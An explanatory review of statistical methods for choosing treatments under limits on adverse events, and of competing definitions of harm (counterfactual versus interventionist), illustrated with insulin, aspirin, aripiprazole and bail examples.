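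BR-O's violations may occur because it has to meet the limit on adverse events only in the data it learns from, whereas PLUC checks a policy on fresh data and adds a margin for error. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues instead suggest that the violations come from errors in the baseline, the rate of adverse events without treatment, which BR-O needs because it limits the total rate. That seems less likely, because they calculated the baseline from a million simulated people, so it should be right to within a tenth of a percentage point.

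The simulations show that PLUC can enforce a limit when its assumptions hold. They provide no evidence about real records, where doctors may have known more than they wrote down and some adverse events may be missing.

### Insulin for type 2 diabetes

Liu and colleagues extend BR-O to treatments that patients receive in stages and apply it to people with type 2 diabetes. Stronger insulin treatment lowers blood sugar more, but it can cause hypoglycaemia (blood sugar that is too low), which can lead to brain damage, coma or death.

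Their method sets a separate limit for each stage. It finds the best rule for the last stage first, then for the stage before it, assuming patients will follow the later rule. This works only if the risk of an adverse event at each stage depends on the current treatment and not on earlier ones. That assumption is reasonable for a sudden drop in blood sugar soon after an injection, but not for damage that builds up over years of treatment. The limits also have to be achievable. PLUC can always meet its limit by treating nobody, but if every patient needs some form of insulin, the risk can't be lower than it would be if everyone got the option that was safer for them.

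The 2022 preprint of *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* reports a treatment rule learned with no limit on risk. The rule started every patient on premixed insulin twice a day. If a patient's HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months, was still above 7.0% after 24 weeks, the rule switched them to a premixed insulin three times a day.

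A limit on risk in the second stage changed this step for everyone. Patients whose HbA1c was too high now moved to a long-acting insulin with extra injections at mealtimes, and their HbA1c fell significantly less as a result. Tightening the limit in the first stage shifted the recommendations from premixed insulin towards long-acting insulin glargine. One of the rules learned with these limits recommended the original course of treatment for 50.7% of patients, compared with 100% without limits.

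The results show that a limit can change the recommendations a great deal, with some loss of blood sugar control. Liu and colleagues say the new rules agree better with guidance from the American Diabetes Association, which recommends considering a patient's health before prescribing intensive insulin treatment. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since a rule can agree with a guideline without making anyone healthier. The second-stage limit also replaced one universal recommendation with another, which a doctor could have done without a personalised model.

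### Leaving the choice to the patient

If patients disagree about the weights, or don't know their own, an analyst can avoid choosing for them by recommending a set of treatments instead of one, as Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson (2014) do in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes*. Doubleday describes this as a way to avoid explicit trade-offs.

The idea is to remove only the options that nobody should want. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. Suppose that three drugs have these effects per 100 patients with the same characteristics:

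| Option | Strokes prevented | Bleeds caused |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 4 | 3 |
| Drug B | 3 | 1 |
| Drug C | 2 | 2 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 |

Drug B dominates drug C, so no sensible weights could justify drug C. None of the other three options is dominated. Drug A prevents one more stroke than drug B but causes two more bleeds, so it suits patients who think a bleed is less than half as bad as a stroke. Taking no drug suits patients who think a bleed is more than three times as bad as a stroke.

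This is useful for comparing several treatments, but much less useful for choosing between treatment and no treatment. In the three-group example, treatment improves the main outcome and increases the risk for everyone, so neither option dominates. All 3,000 patients would be told to decide for themselves, including those in group 1, who get ten units of benefit for each unit of risk. Small differences can also change the result. If drug C caused 0.9 bleeds, it would no longer be dominated, although hardly anyone would prefer it to drug B. In practice, analysts need to decide which differences are large enough to matter, which brings back some of the judgement they were trying to avoid.

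Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Near-optimal Individualized Treatment Recommendations*, offer patients a set of all the treatments whose expected benefit is close to the best. A doctor could then choose the one with the fewest side effects. This works well if one of the near-optimal treatments is safe, but the set would leave out a much safer treatment with a moderately smaller benefit.

### Rare events and concentrated risk

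None of these designs can account for an adverse event that nobody recorded. Recording an event only as yes or no also omits its severity. A limit on "any adverse event" treats a rash the same as a brain bleed, but setting a separate limit for each kind of event requires enough data on each.

Rare events are a problem even when recorded. *Policy Learning With Rare Outcomes* (Hatamyar and Kreif, 2023) compares ways of learning policies from such data. In its simulations, decision trees that used estimates of τ(x) led to better policies than trees that used doubly robust scores directly.

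A likely reason is that the scores are extremely uneven. Suppose 1% of patients bleed whether or not they take a drug, and a coin toss decides who gets it. A treated patient who bleeds scores 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and one who doesn't scores −0.01/0.5 = −0.02. The scores correctly average zero, but a search for the best policy may produce rules based on the few patients who happened to bleed. Estimating τ(x) first smooths out some of this noise.

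To check whether a policy stays within a limit on the average risk, an analyst needs only the total number of adverse events that the policy adds, not an accurate h(x) for every kind of patient. If h(x) is poor, the policy will produce less benefit than it could, but the check can still prevent it from exceeding the limit. This partly answers the worry, raised by the aspirin trials, that researchers can't reliably predict which patients a drug will injure.

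The disadvantage is that an average does not show who bears the risk. In the three-group example, the 250 treated people from group 2 are a ninth of those treated but suffer half of the extra adverse events. Each of them faces an added risk of 12 percentage points, although the policy limits the average added risk to 2.

The number of adverse events the limit allows also depends on who is counted in the population. Suppose a hospital adds 3,000 people to its records who have no use for the drug and never receive it. The same limit of 0.02 now allows 120 extra adverse events instead of 60, so the policy can treat 750 people from group 2 instead of 250, even though the drug is no safer and nobody has decided to accept more risk.

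A limit on each patient's risk would prevent this. Zhu and colleagues (2024) set such limits in a method for choosing schizophrenia treatments. In the three-group example, a limit of 0.02 for each patient would protect all of group 2 and reduce the mean benefit only from 0.092 to 0.083. But this approach depends on an accurate h(x), which the data are least likely to provide for rare events.

### Protecting people with the worst outcomes

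Another way to guard against concentrated losses is to keep a single outcome but judge policies by something other than its overall average. A *quantile objective* maximises the outcome at a chosen rank, such as the median or the 10th percentile. A *worst-case average* maximises the mean outcome among, say, the worst-off tenth of people. A *variance penalty* lowers a policy's score more the more widely its outcomes vary.

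A comparison of three imaginary drugs shows that these objectives can lead to different choices. The figures are years of survival for ten typical patients, and the last column uses a penalty of 0.1 times the variance.

| Drug | Survival | Mean | Median | Mean of worst tenth | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | nine live 8 years, one lives 1 | 7.3 | 8 | 1 | 6.9 |
| E | all live 6 years | 6.0 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
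| F | nine live 6 years, one lives 20 | 7.4 | 6 | 6 | 5.6 |

Drug F has the best average and drug D the best median, but the median does not reflect how early one patient on drug D dies, after only a year. Even the 20th percentile would not reflect this, because a quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. The worst-case average does, so drug D ranks last on that measure. Drugs E and F tie on it, because the patient who lives 20 years does not count towards the worst-case average.

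The variance penalty ranks drug F last, which is hard to defend. Nine patients survive as long on drug F as on drug E, and the tenth survives 14 years longer. Those extra years lower drug F's score because variance includes departures above the average as well as below it. The worst-case average is a better measure for someone who wants to avoid early deaths.

Like the average, all three objectives depend only on the distribution of outcomes under a policy, which a trial can measure. They therefore protect people who end up badly off, who may not be the people the treatment made worse off. The patient who lives for one year on drug D might have lived for six years without it, or for a month. If it would have been a month, the drug helped the patient, but the short survival still counts against the drug.

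With a yes/no outcome such as survival, the average determines the whole distribution, so these objectives can't distinguish between treatments with the same average. Treatments 1 and 2 in Richens and colleagues' example both have a survival rate of 80%, so they have the same quantiles, worst-case averages and variance. Recording more outcomes would not help, because death is the only harm in the example and the objective already counts it. Richens and colleagues conclude that no objective based only on what actually happens can be enough.

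## The view that harm to an individual should weigh more than benefit withheld

An objective based only on outcomes treats killing a patient the same as failing to save one. Many people think killing is worse. Doctors learn the maxim "first, do no harm", and Richens and colleagues cite the philosopher W. D. Ross for the view that a doctor's duty not to harm patients comes before the duty to benefit them.

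Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, illustrate the distinction with a familiar example. Five hospital patients will die unless each gets a different organ, and a healthy man called Billy is walking past. Under a rule that maximises the expected number of survivors, doctors would kill Billy for his organs, since this would save five lives and end one. Under a rule that minimises harm, they would leave him alone, because taking his organs harms him, while sparing him makes nobody worse off than they already are.

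Billy would bear all of the harm and get none of the benefit, whereas a patient choosing between treatments 1 and 2 in Richens and colleagues' example faces both possibilities herself. She has an 80% chance of surviving with either treatment, so if survival is all she cares about, she has no reason to prefer treatment 1. The preference makes sense only if she also cares whether she dies of the disease or the treatment, or if doctors bear a special responsibility for the deaths they cause.

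### Comparing people with how they would have been

Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual comparative account, which they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off.

Taken literally, this definition implies that harm is almost everywhere. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but few people would say she harmed him. Richens and colleagues avoid this by comparing what she did with a default action. Alice has no obligation to give the clubs away, so the default is to keep them. If she worked in a golf shop and Bob had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him.

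To turn this into a formula, let G be a person's utility under the treatment minus their utility under the default action. Among people with the same characteristics, the expected benefit B and the expected harm H are

B = E[max(0, G)]

H = E[max(0, −G)]

People who lose from the treatment add nothing to B, and people who gain add nothing to H. For any one person, max(0, G) − max(0, −G) is simply G. If G is 3, this is 3 − 0, and if G is −2, it is 0 − 2. Averaging over everyone gives

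B − H = E[G]

Expected benefit minus expected harm therefore equals the gain in expected utility. When the outcome is survival or death, B is the share helped, H is the share harmed, and their difference is the CATE. With other outcomes, the size of each gain or loss also matters. If a treatment adds three years of life for 60% of patients and takes two years from 20%, then B is 1.8 years, H is 0.4 years and the average gain is 1.4 years.

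Anyone who maximises expected utility is therefore willing to cause any amount of extra harm in return for slightly more extra benefit.

### Giving harm extra weight

Richens and colleagues' remedy is to subtract a penalty for harm. They replace utility U with a harm-penalised utility,

V = U − λ × harm

where λ is the planner's harm aversion. Unlike the price λ that results from a limit on adverse events, this λ is a number the planner chooses. Compared with the default action, a treatment's expected score is

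B − (1 + λ)·H

At λ = 0, this is the ordinary gain in expected utility, and at λ = 1, harm counts twice as much as benefit. Here are the scores for the two treatments, in percentage points, with no treatment as the default.

| Option | Survival | B | H | Expected V at λ = 1 | Expected V at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
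| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 70 | 40 |

Any λ above zero favours treatment 1 over treatment 2. But harm aversion can also lead to more deaths. Treatment 2 helps four patients for each one it harms, so it counts as better than no treatment only if λ is below 3. If treatment 1 were unavailable, a planner with λ = 4 would treat nobody, and 30 more patients in every hundred would die than if everyone received treatment 2.

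Richens and colleagues give no rule for choosing λ, but they suggest a relatively large value for medicine and use values up to 100. A planner with λ = 100 would reject a drug that saved 100 patients for each one it killed.

### The investment assistant

Richens and colleagues use another example to show that harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Alice has invested $80 in the stock market and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment. The assistant can multiply the return, whether positive or negative, by any number up to 20. It can make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever happens. Or it can cancel the investment and give Alice back her $80. The default action is to leave the investment alone.

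| What the assistant maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Average return | multiplies the return by 20 |
| Average return minus a penalty for variance | multiplies the return if the penalty is small, cancels if it is large |
| Average return minus λ times the expected harm | multiplies the return by 20 if λ is below about 12, otherwise makes the trade |

The risk-averse assistant never makes the trade, whatever the size of the variance penalty, even though the trade is certain to leave Alice $10 better off than the default. The variance penalty counts all market fluctuations against the trade, although they would have happened anyway. The harm penalty counts only losses compared with what Alice would otherwise have had, and the trade causes none.

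This shows that the two attitudes differ, but not that harm aversion is better. A cautious Alice might be glad to get her $80 back, because even with the extra $10 she would have about a 14% chance of a negative return. The harm-averse assistant can also be reckless. At λ = 10, it counts harm eleven times as much as benefit, but it still multiplies the return by 20 because the gamble's expected benefit is 13 times its expected harm. A possible loss of $100 then becomes a possible loss of $2,000. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that harm-averse systems can still handle risk badly.

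### Three theorems about factual objectives

Richens and colleagues also try to prove that the problem extends beyond the particular objectives in these examples. They define a factual objective as the average of any score that depends on a person's characteristics, the action and the outcome. Examples include average survival, profit and user ratings. They call an action strictly harmful if some alternative causes less expected harm and has at least as high an expected utility. Treatment 2, for example, is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available.

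Theorem 2 states that a planner who maximises harm-penalised utility with any λ above zero never chooses a strictly harmful action. This follows directly from the definitions, since the less harmful alternative would have a higher score.

Theorems 3 and 4 concern changes in the environment that alter how actions lead to outcomes. Both assume that people's welfare depends on what happens to them and not just on which action the planner takes. Under Theorem 3, there is always some change after which maximising expected utility can lead to a strictly harmful choice. Theorem 4 extends this to every factual objective, provided the planner has at least two options besides the default.

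Two imaginary drugs, P and Q, illustrate the idea behind Theorem 4. Half of all patients survive untreated, and each drug raises survival to 80%. In one population, all the patients who die on drug P would have died anyway, while half of those who die on drug Q would have lived untreated, so drug P harms nobody and drug Q harms 10% of patients. In a second population, everyone who dies on drug P would have lived untreated, so drug P harms 20%, while drug Q still harms 10%. The survival rates are the same in both populations, so a factual objective has to rank the drugs the same way in both. It therefore makes the more harmful choice in the second population if it favours drug P, and in the first if it favours drug Q.

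Even a designer who knows that treatment 2 kills some patients therefore cannot reliably fix the problem by counting a death on treatment 2 as worse than a death on treatment 1, or by training the system on feedback from doctors who object to such deaths. Either approach might work for the original patients but go wrong for others. Retraining the system on the new patients would not help, because their outcomes could look exactly the same as those of the original patients.

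Richens and colleagues conclude that standard machine-learning systems are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain changes in the environment. They prove only that such a change exists, by choosing one that defeats whatever objective the planner has chosen. The proof doesn't show how often real populations change in this way.

Theorem 3 also covers only a narrow case. A planner who maximises expected utility chooses an option that no alternative can beat on that measure, so the choice can be strictly harmful only if a less harmful alternative ties with it exactly. If treatment 2 saved 81% of patients instead of 80%, choosing it over treatment 1 would no longer be strictly harmful, even though it would still kill nearly 10% of patients who would otherwise have lived. Someone who objects to that choice has to argue that avoiding those deaths is worth the lower survival rate, and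 the theorem doesn't support that claim.

The comparison with harm-penalised utility is also not quite fair. Theorem 2 assumes that the planner can calculate the harm, which requires knowing what would have happened to patients under the default action. A planner with only survival rates could not tell which of the two populations they were dealing with, whatever they wanted to maximise. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using the highest harm rate that the data allow. But the survival rates allow a harm rate of up to 20% for both treatment 1 and treatment 2, so a planner who followed this advice could not distinguish between them either.

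All three theorems also assume the definition of harm. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter can accept the proofs and still see nothing wrong with choosing drug P in the second population, since 80% of patients survive on either drug.

### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues apply their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They use a model from Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, who combined five double-blind randomised trials in schizoaffective patients. The outcome is the improvement in a patient's score on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which rates 30 items from 1 to 7. At a dose of a milligrams a day, the improvement is

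Y = θ₁·a + θ₂·f(a) + ε

The curve f(a) allows the benefit to level off and then fall as the dose rises. The terms θ₁ and θ₂ vary around averages of 0.937 and −1.156, and ε stands for all other variation. The default action is a dose of zero, so the drug harms a patient if their symptoms improve less than they would have without it. The model does not include adverse events.

The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues also note that a somewhat lower dose would cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the average improvement by only 2%. Their formula puts this dose at about 16.3 mg and gives the following figures.

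| Daily dose | Average improvement (points) | Expected harm (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 | 0.0052 |
| 17.3 mg | 10.31 | 0.0012 |
| 16.3 mg | 10.19 | 0.0005 |

Richens and colleagues take this as evidence that ignoring harm will often lead to "extreme harm values". But the expected harm is tiny to begin with. Choosing the lowest dose in the table means giving up about 0.2 points of improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of harm. Few patients would want that trade, and the method recommends it only when λ is very large.

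The harm could also be much larger than the model implies, because the figures depend on assumptions about how a patient's responses to different doses are related. The model assumes that ε is the same for a patient at every dose, so ε cancels out when the drug is compared with no drug. It also assumes that the variation in θ₁ and θ₂ captures how patients differ in their response. But *Antipsychotics for negative and positive symptoms of schizophrenia* explains that Crippa and Orsini's method fits a curve to each study and then allows for differences between the studies. Five trials may have similar average results even if individual patients respond very differently.

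If the effect of 19.3 mg on individual patients had a standard deviation of 15 points around the same average of 10.4, about 24% of patients would do worse on the drug than without it. The expected harm would be about 2.2 points, some 400 times the figure in the table, yet the average results of the trials would be the same.

These assumptions can determine which of two doses is more harmful. To illustrate Theorem 4, Richens and colleagues imagine a population in which outcomes vary more without the drug, and add a term η·(10 − 0.5a) to the equation, where η varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1. They claim that a risk-averse planner would choose a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the one with the greatest average improvement.

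An extremely risk-averse planner would choose about 16.7 mg, where outcomes vary least. Richens and colleagues say this dose causes more harm than 19.3 mg. That is true if a single trait of the patient accounts for all the variation (0.14 points compared with 0.10). If η is separate from the other sources of variation, as the equation suggests, the 16.7 mg dose causes less harm (0.56 points compared with 0.87). Both assumptions imply exactly the same range of outcomes at each dose, so a trial comparing the doses could not show which is right.

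### A rival definition of harm

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) agree that expected utility leaves out something important, but they define harm differently. They quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who calls harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and thinks better-behaved concepts should replace it. They hope to keep the concept of harm by giving a more careful account of causation.

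One of Bradley's examples shows why they think the simple comparison fails. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a moment later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. But the heart attack clearly harmed him.

On Beckers and colleagues' definition, an action or event harms someone if two conditions hold:

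- the person ends up below some default level of well-being
- the action or event, as opposed to an alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

To test the second condition, they imagine changing the action while holding some other facts fixed. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and take away the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. To measure the harm, they subtract the person's actual level from either the default level or the level the person would have reached in the better outcome, whichever is lower. If several comparisons are possible, they use the one that gives the greatest harm.

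Richens and colleagues can also handle such cases, by counting only the harm an action causes through certain routes. They give two examples with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob just before another thief would have stolen $2. In the other, she shoots Bob to give him a quick death just before someone else would have tortured him to death. Most people would say the theft harmed Bob but might not say the same of the shooting. They get both answers by ignoring Alice's effect on the other thief in the first case but counting her effect on the torturer in the second.

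Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets an analyst tailor the results. The objection is fair, because nothing in the causal structure explains why the two cases should be treated differently. But their own default level also gives the analyst a lot of freedom. Suppose that medication keeps a patient stable without curing them, while surgery usually brings a full cure but occasionally kills. The medication causes more expected harm than the surgery if the default is full health, but none if the default is the patient's present condition. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, because it shows what people are disagreeing about. For example, they think that people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain are disagreeing about the default.

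### Harm from doing nothing

The two definitions give very different figures for the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default level. Of the 20% of patients who die on treatment 1, they count the four-fifths who would have survived on treatment 2, for a harm rate of 16%. They count all 20% who die on treatment 2, because the treatment killed them, even if the disease would have killed them otherwise. The same assumptions about patients' hidden traits also give harm rates for leaving patients untreated, and for using treatment 1 as the default action in Richens and colleagues' method.

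| Definition | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, default action no treatment | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Richens and colleagues, default action treatment 1 | 30% | 0% | 16% |
| Beckers and colleagues, default level being cured | 46% | 16% | 20% |

Treatment 1 is less harmful than treatment 2 in every row, but the figures for no treatment differ greatly. Beckers and colleagues' strongest objection is to the zero in the first row, which implies that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They add that doing nothing would then be preferable to treatment 2, which they consider contrary to intuition and medical practice. That follows for a planner who only minimises harm, but Richens and colleagues' planner also values survival and would choose treatment 2 over no treatment at any λ below 3.

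The planner can also choose a different default. If treatment 1 is standard care, then withholding it harms the 30% of patients it would have saved. But with this default, standard care can never count as harmful. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that to find out whether the drug harmed the patient, one should compare it with no drug. In their view, a default is only a basis for comparison, and a harm of zero for the default action means only that it is no worse than itself.

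This reply works for questions about a particular patient after the event. It is less convincing as a guide to choosing treatments, because a planner who maximises harm-penalised utility needs a default before choosing, and different defaults can lead to different choices.

Richens and colleagues have good objections to the third row as well. Beckers and colleagues say that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, although it never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment. If treatment 2 did not exist, the figure would be zero, because all patients who die on treatment 1 would also have died untreated. Doctors usually measure a medicine's harms against a placebo, not against whatever would have been best for each patient. They would normally call treatment 1 less effective than treatment 2 for these patients, not harmful.

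The more elaborate test of causation can also find harm where we would not expect it. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a soldier is drowning in a river while two enemy snipers watch. The first will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. Because the first sniper did not shoot, Beckers and colleagues' test lets us hold that fact fixed and imagine a successful rescue. By this test, the officer harmed the soldier by staying on the bank, even though the soldier would also have died if the officer had attempted a rescue.

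The two approaches also differ in practice. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm is computationally intractable in general, but they expect most real cases to involve only a few variables, each with a few possible values. Richens and colleagues object that even their own aripiprazole model isn't that simple, because a dose can take any value within a range.

Some later researchers use the simpler comparison with what would have happened under another action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses it to bound, from an AI system's behaviour, how much harm the system expects its decisions to cause. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to several treatments and to decisions made in stages, measuring the harm of an option that is better on average against one that is worse, rather than against a single default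 action. But Sawant and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* that comparing treatments two at a time can produce a circular ranking. They prefer to define harm without asking what would have happened to each patient.

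## The view that decisions should not depend on what would have happened

Sawant and Stensrud belong to a group of statisticians who think doctors should compare treatments only by what is likely to happen under each. They consider what would have happened to the same patient under another option irrelevant. Dawid and Senn (2023) are the most outspoken. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, they call the counterfactual approach of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others "dangerously misguided" and argue that nobody should use it in practice.

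### Equal prospects

Dawid and Senn defend the traditional theory of decisions. Someone choosing a treatment needs to know how likely each outcome is under each option, for patients with the same characteristics, and how good or bad each outcome would be. The best option a is the one with the largest value of

Σ μ(y, a)·Pr(Y(a) = y | x)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, call μ an interventionist utility. It can depend on the treatment as well as the outcome, so it can allow for the price of a drug or the pain of an operation. It can't depend on the outcome that the patient would have had under a different option.

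On this view, treatments 1 and 2 in Richens and colleagues' example offer every patient the same prospects. Someone who prefers treatment 1 cares about a fact that nobody can establish. If a patient dies on treatment 2, she must have been allergic, but her doctors can't find out whether she would have survived the disease.

Sarvet and Stensrud say they favour neither approach, but most of their objections are to the counterfactual one. They point out that if policy-makers maximise a counterfactual utility, more people will generally die. This is true, but it applies to any objective other than survival, since a planner who cares about pain or cost will also accept some extra deaths.

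Sarvet and Stensrud's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. No patient ever learns which of the four types she belonged to, so a hospital that adopted a harm-penalised utility could not check afterwards whether the policy had achieved its purpose. They add that a government using such a utility would force an "unverifiable metaphysics" on everyone.

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply that statisticians should not tell decision-makers what to value. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make the policies any easier to check. They also cite an earlier proof by Koch and Imai that analysts can always calculate the average of a counterfactual utility from the outcome rates in a trial only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. When there are only two options, any utility of this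 kind ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary utility, so decision-makers could use the ordinary one and choose the same policy.

### Interventionist harm

Sarvet and Stensrud offer a definition of harm that fits the traditional theory. A treatment causes *interventionist harm* to a patient with characteristics x if

E[μ(Y(1), 1) | X = x] < E[μ(Y(0), 0) | X = x]

In words, her expected utility is lower with the treatment than without it, given what doctors know about her. x includes as many of her measured characteristics as possible while still letting doctors tell whether treatment is better or worse on average for patients like her.

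Whether a treatment is harmful in this sense depends on what doctors can measure, as treatment 2 shows.

| Patients who get treatment 2 | Survival with it | Survival untreated | Interventionist harm | Share worse off than untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allergy test exists | 80% | 50% | to nobody | 10% |
| Tested, not allergic | 100% | 50% | to nobody | 0% |
| Tested, allergic | 0% | 50% | to everyone | 50% |

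In the last row, half of the patients would have died anyway, so the treatment left them no worse off, but they still suffer interventionist harm because their doctor took away a 50% chance of survival. In the first row, the treatment kills people who would have lived, but no one suffers interventionist harm.

If Y is the patient's utility and the estimates are right, the CATE-maximising rule never causes interventionist harm, because it treats people only when τ(x) is positive. Someone who accepts this definition of harm can still criticise the rule for bad estimates or for leaving out bleeding, but not for the 10% in the first row.

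Sarvet and Stensrud argue that their definition is closer to medical ethics. They cite a standard textbook by Beauchamp and Childress, which holds that doctors have a duty not to inflict harm and a duty not to impose risks of harm. When outcomes are uncertain, a doctor violates this duty by departing from a "standard of due care". Clinical trials often set that standard. If a trial finds two drugs equally good on average, a doctor may prescribe either, even though some patients would have done better on the other. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that "first, do no harm" can't simply mean avoiding counterfactual harm.

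The argument works for deciding when to blame a doctor, but it is less convincing as an account of harm, because a careful doctor can prescribe the right drug and still injure someone.

Sarvet and Stensrud make a similar argument about American malpractice law, which requires that the patient would have avoided the bad outcome "but for" the doctor's actions. On one reading, doctors are liable only if anyone could have known at the time that the patient would certainly die with the treatment and certainly live without it. A trial could establish both facts without comparing one patient's two outcomes, even though the test sounds counterfactual. But this test is stricter than the usual standard in civil courts, which is only that something is more likely than not. A trial that finds 70% survival without a drug and 40% with it can't show how likely it is that the drug killed a particular patient.

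### The choice of default

Richens and colleagues define harm relative to a default action. Sarvet and Stensrud object that making no treatment the default, as is usual, is already a moral judgement. Suppose one patient would die only if treated and another would die only if untreated. A doctor who treats only the second saves both lives. But a harm-averse utility gives more credit for withholding treatment from the first patient than for treating the second, because it counts treatment as doing something and withholding it as doing nothing.

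The treatment used as the default can change the decision. Suppose two hospitals have identical patients, and treatment 2 is the only drug available. Both have a harm aversion of λ = 4, so they count harm five times as much as benefit. At the first hospital, nobody gets the drug. Introducing it would help 40% of patients and harm 10%, for a score of 40 − 5 × 10 = −10, so the hospital doesn't introduce it. At the second, everyone already gets the drug. Withdrawing it would help 10% and harm 40%, for a score of 10 − 5 × 40 = −190, so the hospital keeps it. Survival is 50% at the first hospital and 80% at the second, only because they started with different policies.

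Defenders can answer that there are often reasons for a default besides habit. Koch and colleagues describe a judge who must decide whether to release someone awaiting trial or require cash bail, which may mean detention. About 86% of defendants would avoid rearrest if required to post bail, compared with 83% if released. If each defendant's two potential outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge who gives caused rearrests twice the weight of prevented ones would release the defendants. Many people would agree that the state should need a strong reason to interfere with someone's liberty.

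But an interventionist can reach the same decision by counting bail as a harm. The judge should release defendants if imposing bail on one of them is more than 1/42 as bad as a rearrest, because on balance bail prevents only one rearrest for every 42 people. This calculation doesn't assume independence, which no data on defendants could confirm. It also counts the burden on everyone who has to pay, including people for whom bail makes no difference to whether they reoffend.

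### A drug that harms only men

Pearl and his colleague Scott Mueller think interventionists overlook information that could save lives. In *Personalized decision making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2023), they argue that combining a trial with observational records can show who can benefit from a treatment and who can't, even when the trial alone does not.

They imagine a drug for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, it helps men and women almost equally. Researchers also have records of patients who decided for themselves whether to take it.

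| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| *Trial* | | |
| Survival with the drug | 48.9% | 49% |
| Survival without the drug | 21% | 21% |
| CATE | 27.9 points | 28 points |
| *Records* | | |
| Share who chose the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Survival among those who chose it | 27% | 70% |
| Survival among those who declined it | 70% | 70% |

An analyst with only the trial would treat everyone and could not tell whether the drug harms anybody. In the records, where men choose for themselves, 70% survive, but only 49% survive when all of them get the drug. Giving the drug to everyone makes no difference to men who would have taken it anyway, so the extra deaths must be among men who would have declined it and lived. The drug therefore harms at least 70 − 49 = 21% of men.

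The exact figure follows if the trial and the records describe the same kind of men. The 70% who would choose the drug have a 70% survival rate with it, so they account for 49 survivors in every hundred men. The trial found only 49 survivors per hundred when everyone took the drug, so the men who would have declined it all die if they take it, whereas 70% of them survive without it.

The same reasoning applies to men who get no drug. Men who would have declined it account for 30% × 70% = 21 survivors per hundred, which is all the survivors in the untreated half of the trial. So all the men who would have chosen the drug die without it. The drug saves 70% of the men who want it, or 49% of all men, and kills 70% of those who don't, or 21% of all men. The CATE is the difference, 28 points.

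Among women, 70% chose the drug and 27% of those survived, which is 18.9% of all women. In the trial, 48.9% of women given the drug survived. The other 30 points must come from the 30% who would have declined it, so all of them would survive if they took it. The women who would have chosen the drug would all die without it. No woman in either group would live without the drug and die with it, so the drug harms no women.

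### Asking patients what they would have chosen

Interventionists reply that this is a good reason to ask patients whether they want the drug. A person's preferred treatment is a characteristic like age or blood pressure, and doctors can find it out before deciding. Dawid and Senn make this point, as do Sarvet and Stensrud, who calculate the effects for the men in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024). The women's figures can be calculated in the same way.

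| Patient | Survival with the drug | Survival without it | CATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who would choose it | 70% | 0% | +70 points |
| Man who would decline it | 0% | 70% | −70 points |
| Woman who would choose it | 27% | 0% | +27 points |
| Woman who would decline it | 100% | 70% | +30 points |

The CATE-maximising rule now gives the drug to all women and to the men who want it. Survival among men rises from 49% to 70%. For women it stays at 48.9%, compared with 39.9% if they chose for themselves. The patient's preference serves the same purpose as the blood test for the allergy, and nobody needs to calculate how many people the drug harms.

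Knowing that the drug kills the men who would have refused it also helps a doctor decide how to treat a particular man. Mueller and Pearl's figure, that 21% of all men would die with the drug but live without it, doesn't help with that decision.

Mueller and Pearl disagreed with Sarvet and Stensrud's first article in a commentary, which the rejoinder quotes. They called the counterfactual approach "vital for effective decision-making policies" and compared it to imaginary numbers, which they said are "indispensable even in the analysis of real quantities". They also concluded that the records were no use to an interventionist, because the trial had already established that the average effect on men was 28 points.

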